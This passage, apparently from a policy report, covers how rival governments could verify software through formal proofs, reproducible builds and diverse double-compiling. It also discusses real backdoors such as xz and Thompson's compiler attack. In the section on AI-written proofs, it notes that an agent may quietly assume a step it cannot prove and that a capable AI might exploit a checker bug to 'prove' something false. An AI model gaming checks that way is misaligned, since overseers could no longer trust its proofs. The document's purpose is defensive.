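The best-documented effort is the verification of seL4, an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls what all the other programs on a machine can reach. According to Trustworthy Systems, the Australian research group behind it, the kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly (a readable form of machine instructions). The proof covers 7,500 of the lines of C and is 200,000 lines long, or about 27 for each line verified. It is written in Isabelle, a language and checker for proofs. Design, documentation, programming and proof took about 25 person-years, including new research and tools, or about one person-year for every 300 verified lines. The American research agency DARPA later tried seL4 on an unmanned helicopter.

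HACL* is a library of cryptographic algorithms from Project Everest, which began at Microsoft Research in 2016 with partners in France and the United States. Brzuska, Fromherz and colleagues count about 245,000 lines of source in HACL*, including specifications and proofs, from which the project's tools generate 135,000 lines of C and assembly (*Project Everest*, 2025). Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel all use parts of it. EverCrypt gives programs a single way to call these algorithms and picks the fastest version that the processor supports. The ratio of proof to code looks much lower than seL4's, partly because the researchers often wrote one general version of an algorithm and generated several specialised ones from it.

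Everest's effort is harder to estimate. At the start, 25 researchers and engineers expressed interest in a five-year project. If all of them had worked full-time, the total would have been 125 person-years, but many were less involved, others joined later, and HACL* was only part of the work. Rechecking takes much less effort. A server with 24 threads can rebuild the whole project, about 1.3 million lines, in around two hours.

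The team never finished a machine-checked proof of the TLS handshake, in which a browser and a website agree on keys. Governments that exchange keys in person don't need this proof. One member of the team also spent more than six months on a library for doubly linked lists, in which each item points to its neighbours, because the tools could not easily show which parts of memory each change affected. A terminal can avoid this difficulty by storing alerts in a few fixed-size arrays, which leave far fewer pointers to reason about.

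Fiat Crypto, developed at MIT, handles a narrower task. It takes the large prime number that a cryptographic method uses and generates code for arithmetic with that prime, along with a proof that the code is correct. Google uses the generated code in Chrome. One general proof covers many primes, so its length is a poor measure of the work needed to verify each routine. The code that calls the arithmetic needs a separate proof.

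Jasmin is a language for programmers who want to choose nearly every machine instruction themselves. PQShield's *Formally verifying AVX2 rejection sampling for ML-KEM* describes an assembly version of ML-KEM that is as fast as unverified code. The researchers who wrote it proved that it follows its specification and protects against timing attacks. The messaging service Signal is preparing to use this version in the system that helps users find their contacts.

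Apple, whose cryptographic library runs on more than 2.5 billion devices, published proofs for its versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA in May 2026 so that outside experts could examine them. The proofs took over 50,000 steps. They uncovered a missing step in an early version of Apple's ML-DSA code that could, in rare cases, let a number grow too large and produce a wrong result. Apple says its existing tests would not have caught the error. Such errors are easy to miss because each routine can look correct while passing the next one a number outside the range that routine can handle.

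### What a proof takes for granted

The proof of HACL* is reliable only if its trusted base is correct. That base includes the specification, the proof tools, the translator that produces C, the compiler, the processor and any unverified code that the program calls. The proof tools matter more to rivals than to most users. HACL* is verified in a proof language called F*, which relies on Z3, a large Microsoft program that searches for proofs. F* accepts Z3's results, and a government could not easily write its own replacement for Z3. Isabelle and Lean, another proof language, reduce every proof to small steps that a much simpler checker can verify, so they are a better choice for two governments that don't want to share a checker.

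Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, describes where HACL* has failed in nine years of use. Its developers twice found mistakes in the specifications. More often, users found bugs in the 1,800 lines of unverified C that connect the generated code to different kinds of machine.

Bhargavan is also chief research scientist at Cryspen, whose Rust library libcrux became the subject of a public quarrel in 2026. Cryspen had advertised it as "formally verified" and as offering "the highest level of assurance", according to Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026). But the proofs covered only part of the library. GitLab's *libcrux incorrectly calculates on aarch64* (2025) records an error in unverified code that replaced a processor instruction on machines that lacked it. On those machines the library computed wrong hashes, which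 led to wrong shared keys and invalid signatures. Kobeissi's *Verification Theatre* (2026) reports that a byte-order bug, also in unverified code, caused decryption failures in Signal's software.

Nadim Kobeissi, who runs Symbolic Software, reported further bugs in February. One was in a related Cryspen library, which numbered messages with a 32-bit counter that silently returned to zero after about 4.3 billion. With AES-GCM, a common way of using AES, reusing a number can let an attacker forge messages. At one message an hour, the hotline would take about 490,000 years to reach that limit, but a busy server could reach it.

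Bhargavan replied that these libraries contained both verified and unverified code, that libcrux was still a pre-release version, and that nobody had found a bug in the verified part. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) then described two errors in the specification of ML-KEM and a false statement in a proof that certain 12-bit numbers, which can be as large as 4,095, fit in a single bit. Any checker should reject this statement, but the default settings made the tool skip the slower proofs. Symbolic Software found no automated test that turned them back on, although Cryspen's documentation listed the code as fully verified.

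By June, Kobeissi had counted thirteen bugs, nine in unverified code and four in specifications or proofs. Amazon's verified cryptographic library had the same types of gaps, but the two companies differed in how well they documented the limits of their proofs and whether they ran the proofs automatically.

According to Symbolic Software, Cryspen blocked Kobeissi's account and closed the proposed fixes, then adopted them four days later. Symbolic Software sells security services, so its account is not neutral, but anyone can check the bugs in the public code. Cryspen's advisory, which GCVE (2026) reproduces, credits Kobeissi with reporting two of the bugs. Bhargavan later told The Register "we did not do great with these advisories", according to flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*.

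Each government should run every proof in full on its own computers, whatever the documentation claims, and get a list of every statement the proofs assume without proving. For a program the size of an alert terminal's, this should take hours at most.

### A subtly wrong specification

One of the two specification errors in libcrux was a single wrong number in a rounding formula. ML-KEM shortens numbers to *d* bits to save space and later expands them. To expand *x*, the standard multiplies it by 3,329, divides by 2^*d* and rounds to the nearest whole number. Computers usually round down when they divide whole numbers, so programmers first add half the divisor to get the nearest one. Here the divisor is 2^*d*, but the specification added 1,664, which is the right number for the neighbouring formula, which divides by 3,329.

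If *d* and *x* are both 1, the correct result is (3,329 + 1) / 2 = 1,665. The specification gives (3,329 + 1,664) / 2, which rounds down to 2,496. The Rust code used the right formula, so an honest attempt to prove that it matched the specification would have failed and exposed the error. If both had contained the same mistake, the proof would have succeeded.

Someone planting a backdoor would aim for that second case, with a flaw in the specification and code that faithfully implements it. The best defence is to make the specification short and run it as a program. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes specifications in Lean that follow the published standard line by line, so a reviewer can compare the two. These specifications also run on the official test examples. A test that expected 1,665 would have caught the wrong rounding. Tests help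 less when the planted flaw affects only a rare case, or when the agreed document is itself ambiguous.

Wick points out that small errors in an English translation can be disastrous in an international system, and that an executable specification leaves less room for them. Washington and Beijing could go further by each writing a formal specification, one from the English text and the other from the Chinese, and then proving that the two give the same result for every input. The proof would fail if, for example, one side counted the 512 bytes of an alert before encoding the characters and the other counted them afterwards. The negotiators could then settle the disagreement before anyone writes the terminal's software. Two honest teams can still share a misunderstanding, so people who know how operators will use the terminal should read the specifications too.

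### Functions that nobody agreed to

Even a correct specification may permit behavior the two governments did not agree to. Suppose a proof shows that the terminal displays every alert with a valid tag. The theorem would still hold if the terminal also sent its secret key to anyone who transmitted a certain 32-byte message. Requiring it to display only those alerts would not prevent this, because the key goes out over the network. A theorem about `same` guarantees even less, since it covers only six lines of the program.

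Proving full input-output equivalence comes much closer to Brotz's test of "no additional functionality". It means proving that, for every possible sequence of inputs, all the program's output on every connection is identical to what the specification requires. The 32-byte trigger would violate this equivalence, because the program sends a key where the specification requires a rejection. The specification therefore has to define what happens after every malformed message, full disk and restart, which is tedious to write but also useful for operators.

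The specification must also leave the program no choices. If it allows any value to serve as a random number, a program can be proved correct even though it leaks its key by choosing numbers that encode it, a technique called a subliminal channel.

Information-flow proofs start from what must stay secret. As with timing, they compare two runs of the program, but here they compare the output. If the terminal gets the same incoming messages and typed alerts in both runs but holds different secret keys, everything it sends must be identical except the tags. If the program hid part of a key in the number of spaces after an alert, the two runs would differ there and the proof would fail. The tags are exempt because they depend on the key, so a complete argument must also show that each tag has its one correct value.

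Proving all this about every line of a terminal's code may be too much work, especially for large parts such as the program that draws text on the screen. A kernel like seL4 can help. Its proofs, which extend to the binary, cover what the seL4 project calls "functional correctness and explicit security theorems". The designers could put the keys and the tag calculation in one small program and the screen software in another, and have the kernel keep them apart. A backdoor in the screen software could still show the operator a false alert, which is serious, but it could not read the keys. The two governments would need full proofs only for the kernel, the small program and the settings that define which programs may communicate.

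A proof about software covers only what its model of the machine includes. The seL4 proofs of information flow leave out timing, so a program could still leak information by varying when it acts. Models of a program's inputs and outputs also normally leave out radio emissions and power use.

### Proofs written by AI

For a long time the main objection to formal proof was the amount of specialist work it took, and AI has greatly reduced that. In 2026 Microsoft published proofs for the Rust versions of ML-KEM and the hash function SHA-3 in SymCrypt, its cryptographic library. Test versions of Windows already use this code. A tool called Aeneas translates the Rust code into Lean, AI agents write most of the proofs, and Lean checks them. People mainly review the specifications and the main theorems. A June presentation by the developers of Lean (2026) quotes Son Ho, who works on SymCrypt: "We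 are verifying code faster than we can write it." Microsoft says that agents can greatly speed up work that used to take specialists months, but it doesn't say by how much.

Others divide the work in the same way. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes how two commercial AI systems, Aristotle and Aleph, completed Lean proofs for Rust cryptographic code already in production. At the Beneficial AI Foundation, people write the specifications for curve25519-dalek, a Rust library for elliptic curves, and AI agents can write the proofs. One theorem there is about a routine that stores a large number in five 64-bit pieces. It states that each piece of the result stays within its limit and that the result and the input leave the same remainder when divided by the curve's prime.

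This division of labour works only if the agent cannot change the theorem or add assumptions. An agent that fails to prove a difficult step may assume it instead, as the libcrux settings did by default. Microsoft therefore requires that a finished proof state the desired guarantee and contain no unreviewed assumptions.

In November 2026 outsiders showed that they could check an enormous proof quickly. On the 20th, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, and there was no version that a person could realistically read. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

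A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Volunteers had first confirmed that the theorem correctly stated the hypothesis. This was fairly easy because Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had already published a formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, which experts had examined. The volunteers then compiled the files, compared the theorem with that statement using two independent tools, and ran several checkers written by different authors in different programming languages. Dozens of people compiled the files and obtained the same exported proof.

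*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) provides the exported proof, a file of about 62 gigabytes, and its hash. One independent checker accepted the proof in just under 28 minutes on 80 threads, and another in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64. The proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms. Some older versions of the checkers could not check it because they did not support a feature it uses, so rival governments should agree on checker versions beforehand. Rubinstein (2026) repeated the main checks at the University of Waterloo and published the scripts in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

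Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, a tool from the company whose AI had found the proof. So many people reproduced the result that this does not cast doubt on it, but a government should not let its rival's AI run the check. It can run the whole procedure itself with a handful of published commands.

A government should also be careful when it opens a rival's proof, because Lean source files can run programs while they compile and could contain a hidden attack. The Lean volunteers ran their checks on an export that contains only the steps of the proof and cannot run programs. Beijing could compile American files on an isolated computer, export the proof and carry only the export to the machine that checks it.

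The comparison with the Riemann hypothesis makes the task look a little easier than it is for software. The hypothesis can be formally stated in a couple of lines, using definitions from Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, that many people have used and checked. Even a small alert terminal would need a much longer specification, and nobody outside the project would have used it before. Agreeing on the theorem could therefore take months, even though checking the proof would take minutes.

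Still, proofs greatly reduce the advantage that a better AI gives one side in a joint code review. If the stronger side has to supply a proof, it does the hard part and the weaker side only has to check the result. A very capable AI might look for a bug in the checker and use it to construct a "proof" of something false. Using several checkers by different authors makes this much harder, because they would all have to accept the same false proof. Two of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof, con-leche and con-ron, also come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false one, assuming that the usual axioms of set theory are consistent. Those proofs must also be checked, but each government can write its own checker for that.

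## Checking that the program was built from the reviewed code

Reviewing source code or proving it correct protects a terminal only if the terminal's binary was built from that source. In December 2020, news broke that attackers had got into the systems where the American company SolarWinds compiled its Orion software and had added malicious code during the build. *Reproducible Builds* (Lamb and Zacchiroli, 2021) recounts that the attack severely breached several branches of the US government, and that reading SolarWinds' source code would not have revealed it.

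The direct check is to recompile the source and compare the result with the binary in use, as the British inspectors in Banbury tried to do for Huawei's products. This requires a reproducible build, meaning that anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets the same binary, bit for bit.

Few suppliers offer a reproducible build unprompted. *They don't care about this* (Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues, 2026) examined 115 deployments of trusted execution environments, whose users rely on a signed hash of the running program. The hash is of little use to them unless they can connect it to source code. The researchers could reproduce the hash for only ten of the 115 deployments, and three of those required unpublished information from the developers. For 88, they lacked either the source code or an official build to compare with. Only one of the 12 developers they interviewed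 treated reproducibility as a priority.

### Why two honest builds differ

Dates and times cause more differences than anything else. A C programmer can write `__DATE__`, which the compiler replaces with the current date, and many tools add dates automatically. The best remedy is to leave them out. Where a file format requires a time, both builders can set a variable called `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH`, which many tools use instead of the clock. Its value is the number of seconds since the start of 1970, so both builders would set it to 1790294400 for midnight (UTC) at the start of 25 September 2026.

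Compilers also record where the source files were, so one binary may contain `/home/miller/terminal` and the other `/home/wang/terminal`. The builders can use a directory with the same name, or a compiler option that replaces the start of each path with fixed text.

File order can change far more of the binary. An operating system need not list a directory's files in any particular order, and some build scripts link files in the order they receive them. If `keys.c` comes before `screen.c` on one machine and after it on the other, the functions end up at different addresses, and the references to them change too. The two binaries can then differ in thousands of places and still behave identically. The script should sort the files by name and use a fixed language setting, since American and Chinese systems may otherwise sort the names differently.

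Parallel compilation causes a similar problem. A computer with eight processor cores compiles several files at once, and a poorly written script joins the results in the order they finish. Sorting the results before joining them solves this. So does using a single core, which adds little time when the program is small.

Some tools insert random identifiers or leave unused space filled with whatever was in memory, so two builds of the same code differ. Builders can use a constant starting value for the random numbers and fill the space with zeros. Such differences sometimes expose a security fault. Lamb and Zacchiroli describe two builds of GBrowse, a program for viewing genomes, that contained different values for a secret. The build process generated the secret, so everyone who installed the same package shared it. The same mistake in an alert terminal would put the same key in every copy,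 so each installation should generate its own.

A signature inside the binary is another obstacle to getting identical files, since Chinese auditors can't make an American signature. *Embedded signatures*, a guide from the Reproducible Builds project, which popularised these methods, gives three remedies. Builders can copy the existing signature into their own build, compare the files with a tool that ignores the signature, or strip it from the official file before comparing. For new software, keeping the signature outside the program file is simpler.

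A newer compiler may choose different instructions for the same source, so both sides need exactly the same versions of every tool and library. They should keep copies of these tools and libraries as well as a list of the versions. Researchers recently tried to rebuild 18,904 versions of Android apps that the F-Droid catalogue had once reproduced. According to Reproducible Builds (2026), 83% still compiled, and 94% of those gave identical files. Missing dependencies accounted for 76% of the failures to compile.

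Building the program on two identical virtual machines would hide many of these causes without removing them. The Debian project, which makes a free operating system, tests its packages more strictly by building each one twice under conditions that differ as much as possible. The second computer has a different name and language, its clock is set 18 months ahead, and it lists files in reverse order. Each government could run this test privately before the joint comparison.

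### How two governments would compare builds

The two sides first freeze everything that goes into the build: the source code, third-party libraries, tools, instructions, and settings such as the date. Each side hashes this package, and they confirm that the hashes match. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (2026) distinguishes a build that someone can repeat with all this information from one they can repeat with only the published binary. An inspector who takes a binary off a terminal five years later will have only the binary, so the program should contain a version number that lets the inspector find the frozen package.

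Each government then builds the program on machines that it bought itself and keeps off every network, so that the build can't fetch anything from outside the package. It hashes the resulting binary but does not announce the hash yet. If Washington announced first, Beijing could repeat the number without building anything, and Washington would mistake the copy for independent confirmation. Each side therefore first sends a commitment, as it would when exchanging keys:

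> commitment = SHA-256(country name, random number, hash of the binary)

Once both commitments have arrived, each side reveals its values for the other to check. The random number should be about 256 bits long, and it prevents Beijing from testing whether Washington's commitment matches a binary Beijing already has. The country name prevents Beijing from copying Washington's commitment and later repeating whatever Washington reveals.

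Commitments prevent copying, but they don't help if the rival already knows the result. If Chinese intelligence had tampered with the American build machine, it could work out which doctored binary the machine would produce, and Beijing could commit to that binary's hash. A government therefore learns more from a match among several of its own machines, bought from different suppliers, than from a match with its rival. Even then, a corrupt tool in the frozen package would go unnoticed. *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (2026) explains that a rebuild with the same corrupt tools reproduces the implant bit for bit.

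Lamb and Zacchiroli suggest that when many volunteers build the same program and get different results, users might trust the hash that more than half of them report. Two governments that get different hashes can't form a majority, and if they invited more builders, each would wonder whether the other had recruited some of them. Any mismatch between their hashes should therefore stop the approval.

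The engineers can trace a mismatch by comparing the intermediate files. A program with 40 source files normally produces 40 compiled files, which the linker then joins. Comparing each file's hash across the two builds shows which files differ. If none do, the linking step caused the mismatch. A free tool called diffoscope unpacks differing files and displays their contents in readable form, which makes a stray date or a reversed list easy to see. Each side can run it in its own country on the same two files.

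### Who decides that a difference is harmless

Many projects accept builds that are not identical. Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Build Verifiability for Java-based Systems*, count a build as verified if the outputs are equivalent or someone can explain every difference. In a study of 12,180 Python package releases, summarised by Reproducible Builds, two rebuilding tools produced identical files only 15.4% and 19.1% of the time. When the researchers applied rules that ignore harmless variation, they established equivalence for 60.2% and 78.9% of the rebuilds that started from equivalent source.

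That is sensible for a public catalogue, where nobody can repair every build script, but it is too lenient for rivals, because a very small difference can matter. On Intel and AMD processors, the short instructions for "jump if less" and "jump if less or equal" begin with the bytes 7C and 7E, which differ in one bit. Changing that bit can turn the check *n* < 512 into *n* ≤ 512.

Even bytes that the processor never executes can change what a program does. In 2023 a developer, FC Stegerman, made two copies of an Android app with the same valid signature. One copy had extra data in the block that holds the signature, and the app behaved differently when it read that data. A comparison tool that skipped the block would have reported a match. In the discussion that followed, *hiding data/code in Android APK embedded signatures* (Wheeler, 2023) advised developers not to embed signatures in complicated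 program files.

The safest rule is that nobody may dismiss a difference between the two builds as harmless. Engineers find the cause and remove it, and both governments build again until the hashes match. This could take weeks for a large program, but a small one has few causes to remove. The last approved binary stays in service in the meantime.

A few exceptions to an exact match may be unavoidable, for instance if a chip accepts only firmware with the manufacturer's signature inside the file. Either government can refuse an exception. If they allow one, they should agree before they build on the exact position and length of the bytes to ignore, and check that the program never reads them. Each government can write its own comparison tool in a few dozen lines of code.

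### TrueCrypt 7.1a

TrueCrypt was a free disk-encryption program by anonymous developers. Its source code was public, but most users downloaded the Windows binaries. Soon after the Snowden disclosures, Cryptography Engineering (2013), the cryptographer Matthew Green's blog, drew attention to an earlier analysis of the program. The Windows version filled part of each encrypted volume's header with apparently random bytes, and the Linux version did not. The analysts could see that the published source did nothing malicious with these bytes, but they couldn't show that the official binary was built from that source. An altered binary could have hidden a second copy of the key in those bytes.

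That October, Xavier de Carné de Carnavalet of Concordia University in Montreal compiled version 7.1a from the public source and described the process in an article. Nytro's *How I compiled TrueCrypt 7.1a for Win32 and matched the official binaries* (2013) preserves the article's opening. Much of the work was matching the tools used for the official build, because a different service pack or hotfix for Microsoft's compiler could change the output. The code that runs before Windows starts also needed a separate 16-bit compiler from the 1990s. With the right combination, he got "a very close match" to the official binaries.

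The official files were still about 10 kilobytes larger, because they ended with digital signatures and certificates that only TrueCrypt's developers could supply. *TrueCrypt* (Warren, 2014) summarises the other differences as build dates and times. The header of a Windows program file records when the linker made the file, and it also contains a checksum that can change with that time. De Carné de Carnavalet also translated the machine code of both versions into readable instructions and compared them, because finding harmless causes for other differences proves little if the instructions differ too.

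In *Challenges and Implications of Verifiable Builds for Security-Critical Open-Source Software*, De Carné de Carnavalet and Mannan (2014) extended the work to the sixteen most recent Windows versions of TrueCrypt and attributed every remaining difference to the build process. They concluded that the official binaries were "indeed backdoor-free", which is a stronger claim than their comparison supports. The comparison is good evidence that TrueCrypt's developers added nothing between the source and the binary, but it can't exclude a backdoor in the source, or one that Microsoft's compiler put into both the official and rebuilt binaries.

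The security company iSEC examined part of the source at about the same time. Its *Open Crypto Audit Project TrueCrypt Security Assessment* identifies by hash the archive that the engineers read and states that they did not attempt a reproducible build. They did test the official binaries, but only the reconstruction connected those binaries to the code they had read. In September 2015 James Forshaw of Google found two flaws in TrueCrypt's Windows driver, one of them serious. iSEC's reviewers had missed both, and because the flaws were in the source, every faithful rebuild contained them.

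Rival governments would have found it hard to confirm the match this way, because one side would have had to accept the other's explanation of the bytes that still differed or repeat the whole investigation. If TrueCrypt's developers had archived their build tools, used a fixed build date and kept the signatures in separate files, anyone could have checked the program by comparing two hashes.

### Bitcoin Core, Tor and Debian

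The developers of Bitcoin Core, the main program for running the Bitcoin network, already work roughly this way. Several of them build each release on their own computers, sign the resulting hashes and publish the signatures. A thief trying to add code that steals coins would have to alter all their builds in the same way. The Windows and Mac versions need a signature inside the file, so the builders first confirm that their unsigned binaries match. The holder of the signing key then publishes the signature separately, and each builder attaches it to their own copy and hashes the result again.

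Tor Browser, which hides its users' location, adopted Bitcoin's build tool. In a 2014 presentation, the Tor Project said that several builders signed the full set of packages on ordinary computers and that outsiders could verify a build anonymously. Anonymity helps because an intelligence service doesn't know whose computer to break into. The Tor Project's *Deterministic Builds Part Two* adds that each release contained the versions and hashes of its inputs so that people could rebuild it later. But the rebuild would match only if Ubuntu, the operating system the builders used, hadn't changed its tools in a way that altered the output.

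This method can reproduce most of Debian, a complete operating system. Levsen (2026), in *Reproducing Debian in the real world*, reported on 9 May that a rebuilding service using Debian's own build conditions had reproduced 97.2% of the packages specific to ordinary Intel and AMD computers in forky, the next version, and 98.3% of those that run on any processor. In the harsher test, which varies the build conditions, Reproducible Builds counted 95.4% of forky's packages as reproducible in June, while 3.3% compiled but differed.

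These figures are high for tens of thousands of packages, but every package in a terminal must be reproducible. If the designers picked 50 at random and each had a 97.2% chance of being reproducible, all 50 would be reproducible only about 24% of the time. The designers can instead choose packages known to be reproducible, and avoid most of the others by keeping the terminal small.

Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced in May that the next version of Debian won't accept new packages that can't be reproduced, or updates that make existing packages unreproducible. According to Levsen, the team can grant exceptions, and it does not yet remove older packages that have never been reproducible. Levsen called reaching 100% "a political decision and nothing technical". Two governments starting with new software can decide to require full reproducibility from the start, when it is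 easiest.

### The xz backdoor

Nearly every Linux system includes xz, a compression program. On 29 March 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, disclosed a backdoor in its two latest versions after noticing that remote logins took about half a second longer than usual. Someone using the name Jia Tan had contributed to the project for more than two years and become one of its maintainers.

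Jia Tan had split the backdoor into two parts. The machine code was in the public repository, disguised as the kind of compressed test files that xz needs. The instructions that extracted it and linked it into the xz library were only in the release archive, the package of source code that Linux distributions download. This difference attracted no attention because release archives often contain generated build scripts that are missing from the repository. The instructions took effect only when someone built a Debian or Red Hat-style package for Intel-compatible processors. On systems where the remote login program loaded the library, the holder of a secret key could then run any command. Freund found the backdoor while it was still mostly in test versions of those systems.

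If two governments had frozen that archive and built it separately under the same instructions, the hashes of their builds would have matched and both would have installed the backdoor. The archive's signature gave no protection because Jia Tan had made it. Reviewers of the repository would not have learned much from the test files either, because they looked like meaningless data.

Building from the repository would have kept the backdoor out, since the test files did nothing without instructions that were only in the archive. Comparing the archive with the repository would have exposed those instructions, if the inspectors had generated the usual build scripts themselves and checked every file that still differed. Yan Li and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences have automated part of this comparison with VCAligner, a tool that matches released files to the repository by content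 instead of by version label. Reproducible Builds reports that in their test on 2,984 Python packages, version labels failed for 15%, which left more than 10.3 million changes to search. Matching by content reduced that to fewer than 65,000.

Varying the build conditions could also have exposed the hidden code. Outside a Debian or Red Hat-style packaging process, the same archive produced a clean library with a different hash, and tracing the difference would have led an engineer to that code. For their own software, the governments can also require every file in the frozen package to be either readable by people or generated from a readable file by a recorded command, a rule the disguised test files would have broken.

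In another change, Jia Tan added a single full stop to a short test program in one of xz's build files. The full stop prevented the test program from compiling, so builds using that file treated a Linux security feature as unavailable and left it out. Anyone could read the change in the repository, and every builder who used that file would have obtained the same weakened program.

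## Ruling out a backdoor in the compiler

Matching hashes don't rule out a backdoor that the compiler adds, because two governments that use the same corrupt compiler will build the same doctored program. Recompiling the compiler from its own source may not remove the backdoor, because a corrupt compiler used for that step can insert it again. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained how in 1984.

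### Thompson's attack

A backdoor in a binary normally disappears when somebody recompiles the program from clean source. In a US Air Force report, *Multics Security Evaluation*, Karger and Schell (1974) looked for ways to subvert Multics, an early multi-user operating system. They pointed out that a backdoor in the compiler could reinsert the one in the binary at each recompilation, even if somebody recompiled the entire system. Thompson described how to carry this out in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, and credited the idea to an Air Force document he could no longer identify.

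Thompson first changed the compiler's source so that the compiler checked for a piece of code from login, the Unix program that checks passwords. When the compiler found that code, it produced a login program that also accepted a password Thompson knew. The source of login contained no backdoor, but anyone who read the compiler's source would have seen the change.

Thompson then made the compiler detect its own source and insert both changes into the new compiler it was producing. He compiled this version with the normal compiler, which gave him a corrupt binary. He then removed his changes from the source and installed the corrupt binary as the official compiler. Anyone who used it to compile the clean compiler source got another corrupt compiler, which added the extra password when it compiled login.

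The inserted code has to include a full copy of itself. A program can do this by storing its text as data and using that data twice, once as code and once as the stored text. An English instruction can do the same thing: *Write this twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write this twice, the second time in quotation marks:"* Anyone who follows it writes out the same instruction.

In an incident terminal, the target could be the routine that compares two authentication tags. A corrupt compiler could recognise this routine and make it also accept one secret tag. Reviewers would find nothing in the source, and a proof about the source would still be valid. Reading the binary might not help either, because the program used to display it could also be compromised. Thompson's corrupt compiler also tampered with the Unix debugger.

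Thompson tried the attack on colleagues. Wheeler reports in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that a mistake by Thompson made the corrupt compiler grow by one byte each time someone recompiled it. His colleagues noticed the growth and experimented until the self-copying stopped working, perhaps without realising what it was. The corrupt compiler never left the organisation, and its source code has been public since 2023.

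The attack has a weakness, because the corrupt compiler has to recognise its own source. If the developers rewrite enough of that source, the backdoor may disappear unnoticed. In July 2026, *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* demonstrated a version that doesn't depend on the source. Julien Malka and colleagues corrupted strip, a small utility that removes unneeded information from finished binaries. It was one of about twenty ready-made programs from which the Linux distribution NixOS builds all its other software. The corruption passed to each new copy of strip, although the source was clean, and reached 3,790 of the 3,791 command-line programs in a complete installer. The exception was Firefox, whose build doesn't use strip. All the functional tests still passed.

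Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson* (2015) reproduces a passage in which Thompson says that, instead of the compiler, he could have attacked any program that handles other programs, or even a processor's microcode. The two governments therefore have to check every tool that touches the terminal's binary, including the linker and the assembler, which turns a compiler's readable output into machine instructions.

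### Attacks on developers' tools

Known attacks have mostly been simpler. In 2009 a virus called Induc infected copies of the Delphi compiler, which then put the virus into every program they compiled. In 2015 attackers persuaded app developers, many of them in China, to download a doctored copy of Xcode, Apple's programming software. The security company FireEye estimated that the malicious code, called XcodeGhost, got into more than 4,000 apps. Wheeler lists WeChat and Angry Birds 2 among them. In 2019 Kaspersky disclosed another campaign, ShadowHammer. The attackers had changed one line in the programming software at three or more games companies so that it used a tampered library in place of Microsoft's.

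The SolarWinds attackers installed a program that waited for the compiler to start and then altered a source file during the build, without changing the compiler itself.

A fairly simple check would have exposed each of these attacks. Developers could have compared their copy of Xcode, Delphi or the library with one from the manufacturer, and SolarWinds could have rebuilt its program on a clean machine. Two governments should therefore start by obtaining every tool from at least two places and comparing the hashes.

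Apart from Thompson's own trial, there is little evidence that anyone has used a self-restoring compiler. Wheeler repeats one programmer's story of a former graduate student who had altered a computer's compiler in this way so that login accepted a secret password. But the lack of known cases is only weak evidence of safety, because the attack leaves no trace in the source code. Governments also have more reason than thieves to plant a backdoor that they may not use for years.

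### Diverse double-compiling

The programmer Henry Spencer suggested a test for backdoored compilers in 1998. David A. Wheeler developed it in a 2005 paper and a 2009 dissertation, and named it diverse double-compiling. The test uses an independent compiler, which doesn't have to produce the same binaries as the suspect one.

A is the suspect binary, *s* is its source and T is the independent compiler. In the simplest case, the developers made A by compiling *s* with an earlier copy of A.

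| Step | Compiler used | Source compiled | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary check | A | *s* | should be identical to A |
| First compilation | T | *s* | a new compiler, B |
| Second compilation | B | *s* | should be identical to A |

Suppose *s* consists of two statements, "test" and "add", which together tell the compiler to translate "test" as 10 and "add" as 20. If A is clean, it consists of the numbers 10 20. T has its own translations, 31 and 42, so B consists of 31 42. B's numbers differ from A's, but B was compiled from *s*, so it also translates "test" as 10 and "add" as 20. When B compiles *s*, the result is 10 20, the same as A.

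Now suppose A is really 10 20 99, where 99 is Thompson's backdoor. When A compiles *s*, it inserts the 99 again, so the preliminary check succeeds. But T doesn't insert the backdoor, so it produces the same B as before. B then compiles *s* to 10 20, which doesn't match A, and the extra 99 in A is the code to inspect.

The developers may instead have built A with an older compiler whose source was different. In that case, T compiles the older compiler's source, and the resulting compiler compiles *s*. The dissertation covers this case, which the 2005 paper left out.

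Wheeler formally proved that the test works if its assumptions hold, and tried it on four compilers. One was GCC, the widely used free compiler. Another was a small, deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler, and the test detected the corruption.

One assumption is that the suspect compiler's source describes a deterministic program, because otherwise even an honest compiler could fail the test. The trusted compiler, T, does not have to be deterministic. The preliminary check usually reveals non-determinism in the suspect compiler, as well as missing records of the original settings or libraries.

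The testers also need the right source code, and T must be able to compile all of it. A Java compiler can't compile a compiler written in C, and many large compilers are written using language extensions that only a few other compilers support.

The most important assumption is that T doesn't contain a matching backdoor. If T also recognised *s* and made B insert the 99, the final result would match a corrupt A. T may have other faults, even other backdoors, provided they don't affect these two compilations. The same assumption applies to the machines and tools used in the test. In the NixOS experiment, replacing only the compiler would have left the corrupt strip on both sides of the comparison, where it would have altered both results in the same way. The testers should therefore replace the whole set of tools and run the test on a different operating system.

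A match shows that A corresponds to its source *s*, but somebody still has to read *s*. In 2016, for example, programmers discovered that a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio was inserting telemetry calls into the programs it compiled. Double-compiling would normally not detect this, because it only compares a compiler's binary with its source.

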